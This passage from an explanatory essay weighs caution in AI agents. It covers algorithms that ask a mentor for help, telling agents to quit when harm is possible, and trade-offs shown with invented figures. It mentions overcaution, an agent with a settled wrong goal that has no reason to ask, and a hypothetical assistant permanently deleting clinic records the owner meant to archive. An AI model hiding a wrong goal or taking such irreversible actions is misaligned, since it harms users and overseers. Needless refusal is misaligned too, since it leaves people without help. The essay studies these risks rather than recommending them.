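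Some theoretical results are encouraging. Most learning methods with mathematical guarantees rely on trying everything, which is acceptable only if the agent can recover from any mistake. Researchers have designed an algorithm that asks a mentor for help when a mistake might be irreversible. They proved that, over unlimited time, its performance approaches the mentor's and the share of decisions on which it asks for help approaches zero. They also designed a version, which needs stronger assumptions, for agents that can't reach a mentor but can take a safe action, such as doing nothing.

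Agents based on language models tend to carry on even when there are signs of danger, but a simple instruction can make them more cautious. When researchers told agents that they could quit, and should if they could not rule out harmful consequences, average safety rose by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. A model may not know when to quit, because chat training distorts the confidence it expresses. On multiple-choice questions, chat models' confidence percentages were unreliable but still helped to predict which answers were right.

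The loss of usefulness depends on how well the agent can tell dangerous situations from harmless ones. Suppose that an agent faces 10,000 tasks, of which 100 would end badly without help, and that its developers can set it to be more or less cautious. (The numbers are invented.)

| Setting | Dangerous tasks on which it asks | Harmless tasks on which it asks | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less cautious | 80 | 495 | 20 |
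| More cautious | 95 | 1,980 | 5 |

The stricter setting prevents 15 more failures but requires 1,500 more questions, or 100 for each failure prevented. That many questions would be well justified if the failures were fatal, but a nuisance if they were spelling mistakes. People who have to answer 2,000 questions may also stop reading them carefully. A better detector would reduce both failures and questions, but it would need to understand better what matters to people. Work on such a detector might therefore have some of the side effects that Armstrong expects from value generalisation.

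Caution can also deprive developers of information. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that when a model declines difficult questions, its trainers get no answers to those questions to learn from. It lists as an open problem how to let a model decline unsafe or uncertain cases while its overseers still learn as much as possible.

The approach also assumes that the agent wants help. An agent with a settled wrong goal would gain nothing by asking, just as the AI that wanted houses had no reason to consult the residents about the marsh. The researcher behind the agenda accepts this, and sees caution as part of training an agent to be uncertain about its goal, not as a way to catch one that already has a different goal.

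### An ambiguous instruction at a clinic

Suppose an assistant has spent a year managing a design studio's files, where "clear out" always meant "delete". The studio's owner also runs a clinic, and she asks the assistant to clear out its old patient files. She wants them archived, because the clinic is legally required to keep them, but the assistant is able to delete them permanently.

Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice would affect this assistant only through the research that went into it. Researchers who followed the advice would probably not try to make it better at guessing what the owner means, because that skill would be useful in every other job. They might train it to report honestly what it had deleted or to notice that a clinic is not a studio. At best, this would add a safeguard without making the assistant more capable of harm elsewhere. But the immediate problem is a misunderstanding,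 and ordinary progress in capability might solve that sooner.

A Scientist AI used as a guardrail would estimate the harm from deleting the files. If its estimate reflected the rules on medical records and it reported that estimate accurately, it would block the deletion even if the assistant was fully confident. If it had instead learned to predict a human reviewer's verdict, and reviewers tended not to know those rules, it would allow the deletion. Users could reduce this risk by asking about facts that can be checked later, such as whether the clinic will need any of the files within five years.

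A cautious assistant could ask the owner whether to delete or archive the files, and put them in a temporary folder until it got an answer. The question would take the owner a few seconds to answer. The assistant would not need to know any medical law, but it would have to notice that something had changed, and a folder of old patient files may look much like a folder of old designs. A fixed rule to ask before every permanent deletion would protect the clinic even if the assistant missed the change, but it would interrupt routine work at the studio every day.

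The assistant could also use the guardrail to decide when to ask the owner, consulting her only about deletions that the predictor did not rate as safe with high confidence. This would spare her most of the interruptions. But if the predictor also failed to account for the rules that the reviewers didn't know, it would rate the deletion as safe with high confidence, and the assistant would not ask her about it.
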